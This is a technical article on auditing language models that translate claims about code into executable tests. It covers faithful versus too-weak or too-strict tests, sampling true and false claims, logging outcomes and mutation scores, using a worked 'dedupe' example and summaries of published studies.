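# Auditing language models that turn claims about code into tests

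## What the audit asks and how a test can miss its claim

Language models write a great deal of prose about code, such as comments, documentation and answers to questions about what a function does. Readers cannot easily tell whether this prose is true, even though it is easy to follow. One remedy is to have a second model, the translator, turn each statement into a small executable test. Running the tests on the program is meant to show which statements are true. This works only if each test checks the statement it was made from, and an audit of the translator measures how often the tests do so.

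### From an explanation to a pass or a fail

The procedure splits a prose explanation into claims. A claim is one statement about what the program does that can be true or false by itself. The translator writes a test for the claim, a computer runs it on the program, and the test passes or fails.

Claims about code have to be turned into tests because a machine can't run a sentence. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) illustrates the problem with a program that merges intervals. A model might write that the program should sort the intervals before merging them. If the program sorts by end point when it should sort by start point, no automatic check can use that sentence to catch the mistake. An assertion, a line of code that raises an error when a condition is false, does catch it. But the assertion has to specify which end of the interval to sort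 by, which the sentence left open, and a translator can choose the wrong one.

Researchers have built versions of this chain for several kinds of text. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, applied it to model-written comments on Java methods and called it document testing. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to extract the claims in a coding agent's explanation as formal predicates, which the semantics of the code must imply. In both methods, any mistake the model makes in translating a claim carries over into the check.

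An explanation can also be wrong outside its claims. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained small models to write a rationale followed by a claim in a fixed format that a program could check. On code, the claims were correct but the fluent prose around them described unrelated algorithms, so correct claims don't show that the rest of an explanation is correct.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into the input, the program, its output and the oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. An audit can more conveniently use two parts, a scenario (the inputs and set-up) and a check (the assertion about the result). The benchmark *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this division. Coding agents received one requirement from a Python project's documentation and had to supply scenarios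 and checks separately, so that the researchers could trace a failure to one or the other. Many checks are postconditions, which Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, define as assertions that relate a method's input and output and hold after every successful run. A reference implementation is the program that the auditor takes as correct when scoring tests.

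Much of this research starts from requirements, and if the code disagrees with a requirement, the code is wrong. An explanation, by contrast, describes what the program does. Its claims are true if the program behaves as described, even where the programmer intended something else, so a failing test counts against the explanation.

### One program, one claim, three tests

The program `dedupe` takes a list and returns a list:

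```python
def dedupe(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

The claim is that `dedupe(xs)` returns the distinct elements of `xs` in order of first appearance, and it is true. The phrase "in order of first appearance" also makes clear that a repeated element is kept once, in the place where it first occurred. Without such a phrase, the claim could be read in two ways, and no single test would be faithful to both. Endres and colleagues discuss a similar function whose description doesn't say whether to keep one copy of a repeated number. The programmer wanted [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] to become [1, 3, 4], with both copies of 2 removed. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition for each reading, and only one matched what the programmer meant.

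Suppose the translator chooses the scenario `xs = [3, 1, 3, 2]`. Here are three checks it might write:

```python
xs = [3, 1, 3, 2]
ys = dedupe(xs)
assert set(ys) == {1, 2, 3}                      # T1
assert ys == [3, 1, 2]                           # T2
assert ys == [3, 1, 2] and xs == [3, 1, 3, 2]    # T3
```

T1 is too weak because it compares sets, which ignore order and repetition. A program that returns [1, 2, 3] passes, and so does one that returns its input unchanged. T2 is faithful for this input, because [3, 1, 2] is the only list the claim allows. T3 is too strong because it repeats T2 and also requires the call to leave `xs` unchanged. The claim concerns only the return value, though programmers often want `xs` left unchanged too. A version of `dedupe` that deletes the repeats from `xs` and then returns `xs` satisfies the claim but fails T3.

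Zhong and colleagues separate these two demands when they sort requirements by logical type. Of their 291 requirements, 143 are postconditions on a return value and 14 are frame conditions, which means that a call must not modify some piece of state. The second half of T3 is a frame condition. It would belong in a test of the `Plot.on` method in the plotting library seaborn, because that method is documented as leaving the original plot unchanged. The claim about `dedupe` includes no such condition.

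All three tests pass on `dedupe`. The table shows what we can learn from a single run. In the table, "false" means false for the input the test uses.

| | Faithful test | Unfaithful test |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim true** | Pass (T2 on `dedupe`) | Pass (T1 and T3 on `dedupe`), or fail because the test demands too much |
| **Claim false** | Fail | Pass because the test demands too little, or fail, perhaps for the wrong reason |

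A pass and a fail are each consistent with three of the four cells, so someone who sees only the result cannot tell which column the test belongs to. Checking that the test agrees with a program known to be correct does not help, because the assertion `true` agrees with every program, as Endres and colleagues point out. Formal proof has the same limitation. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) collected 182 programs in the verification language Dafny whose formal contracts do not match their English descriptions. All of them pass verification because the English description is not an input to the verifier.

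Telling the columns apart takes a second program, such as a mutant, which is a copy of `dedupe` with a small deliberate change. The crudest choice is a program that does nothing. *ProgramGym* (2026), which generates test suites for agents that must reproduce a whole program, runs each suite on the reference program and then on a dummy that produces no meaningful output. A test that passes both times, say because it asserts only that the process ended, checks nothing. This exposes only extreme cases, so *ProgramGym* separately checks how strong the assertions are. T1 shows why the separate check is needed, because a dummy `dedupe` that always returns an empty list fails T1 just as it fails T2.

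Some tests cannot fail even when the program is badly broken, because they take their expected value from the program under test. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found one in an air traffic control simulator. A deliberate change to a table of speeds made the loop flown by a waiting aircraft 24% smaller, far outside the test's 6% tolerance. The test still passed because it computed the expected width from the same wrong speed. A similar test in this audit would be the assertion `dedupe(xs) == dedupe(list(xs))`, which holds for practically any program that returns the same output when given the same input twice.

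### Missed violations and false alarms

A test is faithful if it fails on every program that violates the claim in the test's scenario and passes on every program that satisfies the claim. Let C(P, s) mean that program P behaves as the claim describes in scenario s. P satisfies the claim when C(P, s) holds for every scenario the claim covers.

A missed violation occurs when a test passes a program P for which C(P, s) is false in at least one scenario s. If C(P, s) is false in the test's own scenario, the check is too weak, as with T1 and the program that returns [1, 2, 3]. If C(P, s) is false only in other scenarios, the test doesn't run a scenario that exposes the fault. For example, if a test runs `dedupe` on [1, 2, 3], a program that returns its input unchanged will pass, however exact the check is.

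A test raises a false alarm when a program P fails it even though C(P, s) holds in every scenario s. T3 raises one on the version that edits `xs` in place.

The more usual names, "false positive" and "false negative", are easy to misread here. *GAssert* (2021), on a tool that improves assertions, and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) both use "false positive" for a test that fails when it should pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic rewards in model training, uses it for the opposite error, a checker that accepts a wrong answer.

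Formalizing one short problem statement can produce both errors. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming problem that asks for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is absent. For the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the answer is position 1, counting from zero. A formal specification that requires only that the number be at the reported position also accepts position 3, which is a missed violation. Another specification doesn't allow −1, so it rejects the correct answer to a search for 24, which is a false alarm. A third adds a requirement on the input, that the numbers strictly increase, which rules out this list.

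On the tasks of Zhong and colleagues, four coding agents missed the violation in 18 to 35% of cases and raised a false alarm in 15 to 27%. No agent wrote a faithful set of scenarios and checks for more than 63% of the tasks. The researchers then replaced the agents' scenarios with ones known to expose the violation. The checks written by Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still missed roughly three quarters of the violations they had missed before, so better scenarios alone would not have caught them. GPT-5.6-sol's checks now caught about two thirds of the violations they had missed.

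Mughal and Bilal list weak oracles among the risks that studies report most often, but this may reflect how the studies were designed as much as the tests themselves. A study that runs its tests on only one correct program will miss most false alarms, because a check copied from that program's behaviour will pass on it. When Zhong and colleagues also ran tests on correct programs that differ from the reference, false alarms made up 42 to 60% of each agent's failures.

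A translator that fills gaps with guesses can cause false alarms. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had a model write tests for small Python functions from either a full list of rules or a short request plus an instruction to cover edge cases. Tests from the rules never failed a correct program, while tests from the short request did so 33% of the time. The zero seems hard to reconcile with the rates that Zhong and colleagues report, since their agents were also given the requirement. The difference is probably partly because those agents also saw the reference implementation and tended to copy its behavior into their checks, whereas the tester in Haeri and Ghelichi's study never saw the code.

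People write such tests too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks from a benchmark that scores models on repairing real software, using the projects' own tests. The tests enforced implementation details that the task description did not require in 35.5% of the tasks, and checked functions that the description never mentioned in another 18.8%. OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models often failed, so these shares overstate the rate for the whole benchmark. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark were broken. The causes included tests that were too strict and tests that covered too little.

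### The wrong property, or no verdict at all

A test can also check a different property from the one in the claim. Amster and colleagues give the example of a function that should remove the first element of an array. Its contract is otherwise correct in form, but one wrong index makes it describe removing the last element. For `dedupe`, a translator might confuse first appearance with last and expect [1, 3, 2]. Such a test wrongly rejects `dedupe` and wrongly accepts a program that keeps the last copy of each element. An audit should label this error separately, because the translator has to reread the claim to fix it, rather than make the check stricter or looser.

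Other tests stop before they reach their check. The translator may call a function that does not exist or build an input that the program cannot load. In one task OpenAI audited, about the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the task description never mentions, so many valid solutions crash on import. If the auditor counts a crash as a fail, a test that always crashes appears to detect every violation. The auditor therefore needs to count crashes separately from failed assertions.

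### Faithful and sufficient

T2 is faithful, but it tests only one list, and the claim covers every list. Suppose a version of `dedupe` compares each new element only with the first element of its output. Given [3, 1, 3, 2], it returns [3, 1, 2] and passes T2. Given [3, 1, 1], it returns [3, 1, 1], which violates the claim. So passing one faithful test does not settle a general claim, although failing one refutes it.

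Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds two qualifications. If a function has finitely many inputs, a tester can rule out bugs by trying them all, and tests do show whether a function is correct on the inputs they contain. The second applies to claims about a single input. Kang and colleagues give the example of a comment that a method throws an exception when its input is zero. One faithful test is normally enough to decide whether that comment is correct.

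A set of tests is sufficient for a claim if no program that violates the claim passes them all. No finite set of examples is sufficient for a claim about all lists, because a program could contain a special case for each list tested. In practice, sufficiency is a matter of degree and depends on how many plausible wrong programs pass. Faithfulness is a property of the translation and is the translator's first responsibility. T2 captures the claim and needs more scenarios, but testing more lists would not fix T1, because it omits the claim's requirement about order.

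Adding scenarios takes little work if the check does not depend on a particular list. For `dedupe`, such a check would require the output to contain every element of `xs` and nothing else, and the positions where its elements first occur in `xs` to strictly increase. It accepts [3, 1, 2] for the original scenario and rejects [3, 1, 1] for the input [3, 1, 1], where the positions are 0, 1 and 1.

When developers use such tests to score or train models that explain code, a test that misses a violation rewards a false explanation, and a test that raises a false alarm penalises a true one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) attributes this to training that treats a pass as ground truth. The 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi survey suggest that random errors mostly slow learning, but wrong passes that a model can learn to trigger may stall its progress or make its performance collapse.

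## Choosing the claims and tests to audit

An audit measures the translator's error rates on a sample of claims and tests, and a badly chosen sample can hide errors. If every claim in the sample is true, a translator that copies the program's output into its checks will seem perfect. If the auditor throws away tests that do not compile, a translator that often fails to write a working test will seem better than it is. The sample therefore needs true and false claims, easy and hard ones, and every test the translator wrote for them.

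### Document testing, an early translator

When building document testing, Kang and colleagues took 180 public methods from open-source Java projects, favouring those with long developer-written comments because these gave them a detailed reference. StarCoder, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each wrote a new comment for every method, giving 540 comments. The first author compared each one with the developers' comment, the method's code and the other methods it calls, and noted whether any statement was inaccurate and whether that judgement was clear-cut. The second author independently labelled some of the comments, and the two then discussed them. The first author's labels matched the final ones in 87% of cases. At least half of StarCoder's comments, a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's contained an inaccurate statement.

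GPT-3 then translated its own comments into tests in two steps. First, given a comment and the method's signature (its name and arguments), it listed testable properties in the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]". Then it wrote three tests for each property, to cover several inputs. The prompt for this second step also contained the class name, the constructors that create objects of the class, and some example tests. It left out the method's body, because a model that sees the code might base its tests on the code instead of the comment. Kang and colleagues ran the tests and gave each comment a score that rises with each pass and falls much more steeply with each failure.

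In the best case, a failing test identifies exactly which statement in a comment is false. One comment stated that a method returns null when it does not recognise a column key. The translator wrote a test that looks up a column called "UnknownCol" and expects null. The test failed because the method threw an exception instead.

Over the whole sample, the scores separated accurate from inaccurate comments, though not sharply. The evaluation used the 141 GPT-3 comments with clear-cut labels, and the main analysis left out comments whose errors a test of behaviour is not suited to expose, such as a wrong account of what the developer intended. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.67. This is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, and guessing would give 0.5. One possible cut-off removed 46% of the inaccurate comments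 and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of all comments were inaccurate, this cut-off would reduce that share to about 27% of the remaining comments. That is a modest gain, but none of the nine existing methods that Kang and colleagues tried, including asking a language model whether the comment and the code agreed, showed a statistically significant relationship with accuracy.

Two cases show how the translator could fail a correct comment. In the first, it wrote tests that locate a CSV file, a plain-text table of data, and pass its address to the method. The file did not exist, so the address was null and every test failed except those about null addresses. The checks may have been fine, but the scenario was broken, and supplying the missing file would repair the tests. In the second, the comment warned that a method was deprecated, meaning that it was no longer supported and might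 be removed in a later version. The translator invented the claim that calling the method has no effect. Its test added one value to a frequency table, expected a count of 0 and got 1, so it needs a new check.

A later tool, *CASCADE* (2026), addresses this kind of false alarm. It also has a model write tests from documentation, but the model then writes a program from the same documentation. The tool reports an inconsistency only if the existing code fails a test that the new program passes. This rule would probably have suppressed both faulty results above, because the new program would have lacked the CSV file and would have been unlikely to ignore the added value. But the rule doesn't help find missed violations, and it discards correct tests that the new program fails.

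Kang and colleagues did not measure how often the translator made such mistakes. They assumed only that accurate comments lead to passing tests more often than inaccurate ones do, and a figure of 0.67 reflects the translator's errors as well as everything else that makes a test pass or fail. Document testing is now mainly of historical interest, for this reason and because its translator is several generations old. Later audits report rates of translation error. *Generating executable oracles to check conformance of client code* (Jiang, Zhu and Khurshid, 2024) counts how many of GPT-4's checks tested the property described in Java's library documentation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) compares translated assertions about Java methods with known correct versions. Zhong and colleagues come closest to what an audit needs because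 they report missed violations and false alarms separately.

### Tests tend to follow the code

Document testing withheld the method's code as a precaution, and later experiments suggest this was wise. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four models a Java method and a test containing one assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The material came from 24 repositories and covered all four combinations of correct or mutated code with a correct or wrong assertion. An assertion counted as correct if it held for the original program, so the right answer did not depend on which version of the code the model saw.

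All four models still recognised correct assertions less often when the code contained a fault. The drop was 6 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, and it persisted when the prompt included the method's documentation. GPT-5-mini, a newer model that reasons before it answers, did much better on correct code but had a larger drop, from 92% to 65% when it saw the whole class. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy did not change the pattern. This is indirect evidence about translators, because the models were judging assertions rather than writing them. The researchers tested writing only with correct code.

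In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write tests for faulty programs. Each prompt contained a description of the programming task, a faulty solution, or both. Adding the solution to the description lowered the share of faults detected by 13.2 percentage points on average, and by at least 9 points for every model. Tests written from both detected only 1.9 points more of the faults than tests written from the solution alone.

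The number of tests and the share of lines they ran did not explain the difference. Tests written from the description detected more faults, even though in many cases they made the faulty program misbehave less frequently than tests written with the code in view. Those written with the code in view probably reached the fault but asserted the faulty result as correct.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied the same effect in large Python projects. They took 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and made small mutations in the changed code. They kept a mutant only if the project's own tests missed it and a model could write some test that caught it. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code and the mutated new code, with up to six turns to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines. Finally,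 they ran each test on the mutant and on the correct program.

| Mutant | Correct program | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fail | Pass | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Pass | Pass | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail | Fail | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that expected the faulty behavior (first row) were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed the fault (second row). For example, one mutation in SciPy reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the model wrote a test that expected that error. Charoosaei and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance to the rule that a test must pass on the code the model sees, because this rule leads the model to revise a test that has found a fault.

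Their model had no separate statement of what the code should do. A translator has the claim, so it should copy faults less often. The difference may be small, because the task description helped little once a model had also seen the solution, and Zhong and colleagues' agents tended to follow a faulty program even when they had the requirement.

### A false claim about `dedupe`

Suppose an explanation states that `dedupe(xs)` returns the distinct elements of `xs` in order of last appearance. This is false, since the program orders them by first appearance. In the list [3, 1, 3, 2], the last 3 comes after the 1 and before the 2, so the claim predicts [1, 3, 2]. Two translators might write these tests:

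```python
xs = [3, 1, 3, 2]
assert dedupe(xs) == [1, 3, 2]    # F1, written from the claim
assert dedupe(xs) == [3, 1, 2]    # F2, written from the code
```

F1 is faithful. It fails because `dedupe` returns [3, 1, 2], and the failure correctly counts against the claim. For F2, the translator worked out what the code returns and used that as the expected value, so the test passes and wrongly confirms the claim.

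Both translators would have written [3, 1, 2] for the true claim, "in order of first appearance", so an auditor can't distinguish them by sampling only true claims, however large the sample. Evaluations of generated tests often have the same problem because they mostly start from code without bugs, as *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) points out.

The false claim would also pass a test on [1, 2, 2, 3], because both orders give [1, 2, 3]. The auditor should therefore record whether the claim and the program disagree on the input the translator chose.

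A translator that misread the claim as "in reverse order" might expect [2, 1, 3], and its test would fail on `dedupe` just as F1 does. To separate the two, the auditor can write a program for which the claim is true:

```python
def dedupe_last(xs):
    return dedupe(xs[::-1])[::-1]
```

This reverses the list, keeps the first copy of each element and reverses the result, so the last copy of each element remains, in the original order. For [3, 1, 3, 2] it returns [1, 3, 2]. With `dedupe_last` in place of `dedupe`, F1 passes and the misreading still fails.

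### What to show the translator

The translator should normally see the claim, the signature and whatever it needs to build inputs, but not the function body. It should also start in a new conversation, because a model that has just explained the code still has that code in its context. In the 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written in a conversation that already contained the faulty solution detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description in a new conversation. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not make up for showing them the code, and the detection rate was still about 13 points lower than with the description alone.

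A translator that can't see the code may not know how to create the objects a method needs. In document testing, providing the class name, the constructors and example tests each raised the share of comments that received at least one runnable test. But example tests can reveal the expected results. When Kang and colleagues took their examples from an automatic test generator, they replaced the strings and numbers, which the model often copied, with dummy values. An example for `dedupe` should show how to call the function without showing that [3, 1, 3, 2] becomes [3, 1, 2].

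In the 2024 experiment on judging assertions, replacing the test and variable names with meaningless ones lowered accuracy by up to 15 points, so the models were evidently also using names to guess the intended behaviour. This helps when the claim agrees with the name, but if the function were called `keep_first`, a translator might silently correct a claim about last appearance. The auditor can check for this by repeating some of the false claims with a neutral function name.

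If the translator is normally given the code, the audit has to provide it too, or the error rates will be those of a different system. Running the same claims without the code is also worthwhile, because the difference between the two detection rates on false claims shows how much providing the code reduces detection.

### Where to find false claims

The most realistic false claims are those that models have written. Finding them requires checking explanations against the code by hand, which is slow, and they may be rare. In the dataset behind *CASCADE*, code and documentation disagree in 71 pairs and agree in 814. At that ratio, a random sample of 100 claims would contain about eight false ones, too few for a useful estimate of the detection rate. It is better to sample true and false claims separately, in similar numbers, and to restore the natural proportions only when estimating how often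 a verdict will be wrong in practice. Annotators should label the claims before seeing any test results.

Some claims will be hard to label. In the study by Kang and colleagues, only 141 of the 180 comments GPT-3 wrote had a clear-cut label. Dropping the rest makes the results easier to interpret, but a translator in use will also receive ambiguous claims, so the auditor should keep them as a separate group and report how many there were.

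An easier way to get false claims is to alter true ones, as the dedupe example does by changing "first" to "last". The auditor then knows exactly what is false and can produce as many examples as needed. Liu and colleagues built 66 tasks in roughly this way. Altered claims may be unusually hard to translate, because they describe behaviour that looks like a mistake. In that study, the models' first translations were correct much less often for altered assertions than for true ones. An error rate measured on altered claims may therefore overstate the rate on plausible false claims that a model writes itself.

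The auditor can also leave the claim alone and change the program until the claim is false, as Liu and colleagues did for another 20 tasks. The original program still satisfies the claim, so it serves the purpose of `dedupe_last` without extra work. The weakness of this method is that the faults can be unrealistic. Charoosaei and colleagues looked at the tests that had revealed a fault and found that many of the mutations were obvious and unrealistic.

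Auditors can reasonably take their main rates from naturally occurring false claims, use altered claims and programs to enlarge the sample, and report results for each source separately. If the rates differ widely, those from the natural claims are the better guide to everyday use.

### Easy and hard claims

Published success rates vary widely with the difficulty of the material. Jiang and colleagues found that 96.0% of GPT-4's checks for documented properties and 97.2% of its checks for exceptions tested the right thing. The documentation covered five of the most widely used parts of Java, including `String` and `List`, and was carefully written and almost certainly familiar to the model. The best agent in Zhong and colleagues' study reached 63% on requirements for features of 13 Python projects, where each violation had to be subtle enough to pass the project's own tests. The scoring also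 differed, since Jiang and colleagues assessed the checks themselves, while Zhong and colleagues ran them on several programs. Even so, a translator could look excellent or mediocre depending on which kind of claim made up the sample.

Researchers sometimes make a sample hard on purpose. In the 2026 experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues discarded any faulty program that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then kept the one that failed the fewest for each task. This makes the comparison between prompts sensitive, but the 25% detection rate applies only to subtle faults.

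An auditor can group claims before sampling, for example by whether they concern a return value, an exception or a change of state, and by how many conditions they contain. Drawing from every group keeps simple claims about return values from dominating the sample. Zhong and colleagues took a similar approach across features when they cut their 291 tasks to 100. They included at least one task from each of the 30 features and filled the remaining places in proportion to each feature's size.

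The sample should also cover many programs, because tests for the same program tend to succeed or fail together. Charoosaei and colleagues classified 3,483 tests for SciPy and found that 16.9% endorsed the fault. If the tests were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 15.7% to 18.1%. But the tests came from at most 50 changes, and when the researchers accounted for this, the interval widened to between 8.4% and 26.2%. A few claims from each of 100 programs are therefore much more informative than hundreds of claims from a handful of programs.

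### Which tests to keep and what to log

The auditor should keep every test and separately report those that do not compile. Dropping them can exclude many tests, and far more from some models than from others. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 unit tests that language models had written for functions, and only 72.1% ran successfully and contained more than a placeholder. The failure rate was 13.4% for GPT-5.4 and 65.3% for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

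An audit that scores only the tests that run can favor a translator that produces fewer faithful tests. Suppose two translators each receive 100 claims. The first writes 87 tests that run, of which 61 are faithful, and the second writes 35 that run, of which 28 are faithful. Among the tests that run, the second translator looks better, at 80% faithful against 70%, even though it produced faithful tests for fewer than half as many claims. The claims that drop out are probably also harder, such as those that need elaborate objects, which would make the second translator look better still.

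An audit should also count claims that receive no test. GPT-4 wrote checks for 352 of the 390 properties in the documentation, and 338 of those checks were correct. Jiang and colleagues report this as 96.0%, but the share of all 390 properties with a correct check was 87%.

A test that does not compile can still show that the translator understood the claim. Jiang and colleagues read the checks that failed to compile and counted a check as correct if it expressed the right property. One was meant to establish that a copied object is independent of the original, but used a class that did not exist. Such a test needs a small repair, whereas a test that compiles and checks the wrong property may go unnoticed. The log should make it possible to tell these cases apart:

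| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| No test | The claim, and any reason the translator gave |
| Does not compile | The error, and whether the check expresses the claim |
| Set-up fails | What was missing, such as the CSV file |
| Placeholder | The check that can never fail |
| Check runs | Pass or fail, with the input and the expected and actual results |

Expected and actual results are worth keeping because "fail" alone doesn't show why a test failed. In the study by Charoosaei and colleagues, 4,763 tests failed on both the correct and the mutated program, only 5% of them because the test could not be imported or found. The rest ran and failed normally, so an auditor who looked only for crashes would have mistaken nearly all of them for genuine verdicts.

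Each entry also needs the claim's label and source, the full prompt, the model version and the attempt number. Models can generate different tests from the same prompt, so Kang and colleagues ran most of their experiments five times.

The log should include every attempt, because many systems send a failing test back to the model for revision, and the failure may be the correct result if the claim is false. A translator could write F1, see it fail on `dedupe`, change the expected value to [3, 1, 2] and submit F2. Charoosaei and colleagues found 626 tests that revealed a fault. All of them still failed when the model ran out of turns, so a system that kept only passing tests would have deleted them. In the 2026 experiment, Konstantinou and colleagues let the models repair compilation errors but not failed assertions, and the same rule suits an audit.

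## Mutation testing: whether a test fails when the program is wrong

Mutation testing measures how often a test fails when the program is wrong. The auditor makes mutants, which are copies of the program with small deliberate errors, and counts how many the test rejects. Programmers have long used this method to find weak tests, and researchers now apply it to assertions that language models write from prose.

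### The procedure

An audit of one test takes four steps:

1. Run the test on the original program and confirm that it passes.
2. Generate mutants. A tool usually does this with fixed rules called mutation operators, such as replacing `==` with `!=`.
3. Run the test on every mutant. If the test fails, it kills the mutant. If it passes, the mutant survives.
4. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number of mutants that are not equivalent to the original. The result is the mutation score.

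A faithful test of a false claim fails on the original program, so the first step rules it out. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) did not use mutation testing on buggy code for a similar reason. For a false claim, the auditor should instead start from a program for which the claim is true, such as `dedupe_last` for the claim about last appearance. The original program, `dedupe`, can then be one of the mutants.

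### Equivalent mutants

An equivalent mutant has different code from the original but behaves identically on every input. Suppose a mutation changes the loop in `dedupe` to this:

```python
for x in xs + xs[:1]:
```

The loop now visits the first element a second time at the end. That element is already in `out`, so the function returns the same list as before. No test can detect the change, even though it looks like a fault.

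*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies have found between 4% and 39% of mutants to be equivalent. If the auditor left these in the denominator of the mutation score, tests that caught every other mutant would score only 61% to 96%. This error varies by program, so it can also distort comparisons between translators that worked on different programs.

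Tools can find some equivalent mutants, but no algorithm can find them all, because whether two programs behave identically is undecidable in general. Shu and colleagues compared methods on 3,302 pairs of Java programs and 1,088 pairs of C programs. On the Java pairs, language models beat compiler-based methods by 75% on average in F1, a measure that combines the share of equivalent mutants a method finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Models that the researchers had trained further for this task did best, and prompting alone did worse.

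Equivalent mutants are hardly a problem for some uses of mutation testing. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that writes tests to kill particular mutants and shows engineers only the tests. A mutant that a test has killed is not equivalent, so the engineers never see an equivalent one. An auditor, however, cannot ignore the surviving mutants, because they are the evidence that a test is weak.

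Benchmarks often avoid the problem by keeping only mutants that fail at least one test in a large reference suite. This removes every equivalent mutant, but also any real fault that the reference suite misses. Those faults are likely to be subtle, so the scores may be too high.

### Scoring the three tests of `dedupe`

The claim is again that `dedupe(xs)` returns the distinct elements in order of first appearance. Here are three programs that violate it:

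```python
def m1(xs): return sorted(set(xs))            # M1: sorted order
def m2(xs): return dedupe_last(xs)            # M2: order of last appearance
def m3(xs): return xs                         # M3: input unchanged
```

These changes are larger than those a mutation operator makes, but each is a mistake a programmer could plausibly make. The table shows the test results on `xs = [3, 1, 3, 2]` when the auditor replaces `dedupe` with each mutant.

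| Test | M1 returns [1, 2, 3] | M2 returns [1, 3, 2] | M3 returns [3, 1, 3, 2] | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (compares sets) | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 of 3 |
| T2 (expects [3, 1, 2]) | Fail | Fail | Fail | 3 of 3 |
| T3 (T2, and `xs` unchanged) | Fail | Fail | Fail | 3 of 3 |

The score shows that T1 is a weak test, although it passed on the original program just as T2 did. But T2 and T3 get the same score, even though T3 requires something that isn't stated in the claim. To separate them, the auditor needs a program that satisfies the claim but fails T3, such as the version that edits `xs` in place.

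The scenario affects the score too. Suppose a test calls `dedupe` on [1, 2, 2, 3] and expects [1, 2, 3]. M1 and M2 both return [1, 2, 3] for this list, so the test kills only M3 and scores 1 of 3, even though it checks the exact output. The auditor can recognise such cases by comparing each surviving mutant's output with the original's. If the outputs are the same, the mutant survived because of the scenario, not the check.

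Zhao and colleagues report a raw score, which divides by all the mutants of a method, and a normalized score, which divides only by the mutants whose changed code the tests ran. The normalized score is fairer to tests that cover only one part of a long method. It would not help here, because the test on [1, 2, 2, 3] runs the changed code in M1 and M2, and both happen to return the right answer.

### Mutation scores for assertions written from prose

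Endres and colleagues adapted this measure to assertions that a model writes from a description, a task they call nl2postcond. They used EvalPlus, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, each with a description, a reference implementation and an average of 775 tests. For each problem, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model StarChat each wrote ten postconditions with each of four prompts, 19,680 in all.

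The evaluation has two stages. A postcondition is test-set correct if it holds for the reference implementation on every test input. The assertion `true` meets this standard, so the second stage gives each correct postcondition a bug-completeness score, the share of faulty programs that it rejects on at least one test input. Let Q(i, o) mean that postcondition Q accepts output o for input i, let T be the set of test inputs and let B be the set of faulty programs. Then:

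```
score(Q) = |{ b in B : Q(i, b(i)) is false for some i in T }| / |B|
```

Endres and colleagues generated faulty programs with GPT-3.5 instead of mutation operators. An operator changes one or two symbols, whereas a person may get a problem wrong with quite different code. They asked the model for 200 solutions to each problem and kept those that failed a test. Where this gave too few, they requested another 200, each with a deliberate error. They then kept one program from each group that failed exactly the same tests, which left between 4 and 233 per problem, with a median of 55.

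Two of the prompts were for a postcondition covering the whole behaviour, and the other two were for one covering a single aspect. The table gives GPT-4's results when it was given only the description. "Natural mistakes" are GPT-3.5's faulty solutions to the problem.

| Postcondition covers | Test-set correct | Mean score, all faulty programs | Mean score, natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole behaviour | 63% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
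| One aspect | 77% | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Postconditions about one aspect were more often correct, and at least one of GPT-4's ten attempts was correct for 158 of the 164 problems. They also rejected far fewer faulty programs. For an audit, this is only partly a weakness, because a test of one claim should accept a program that satisfies that claim and goes wrong elsewhere. The average score of 0.52 does not show how many of the missed faults violated the property being tested and how many were unrelated to it.

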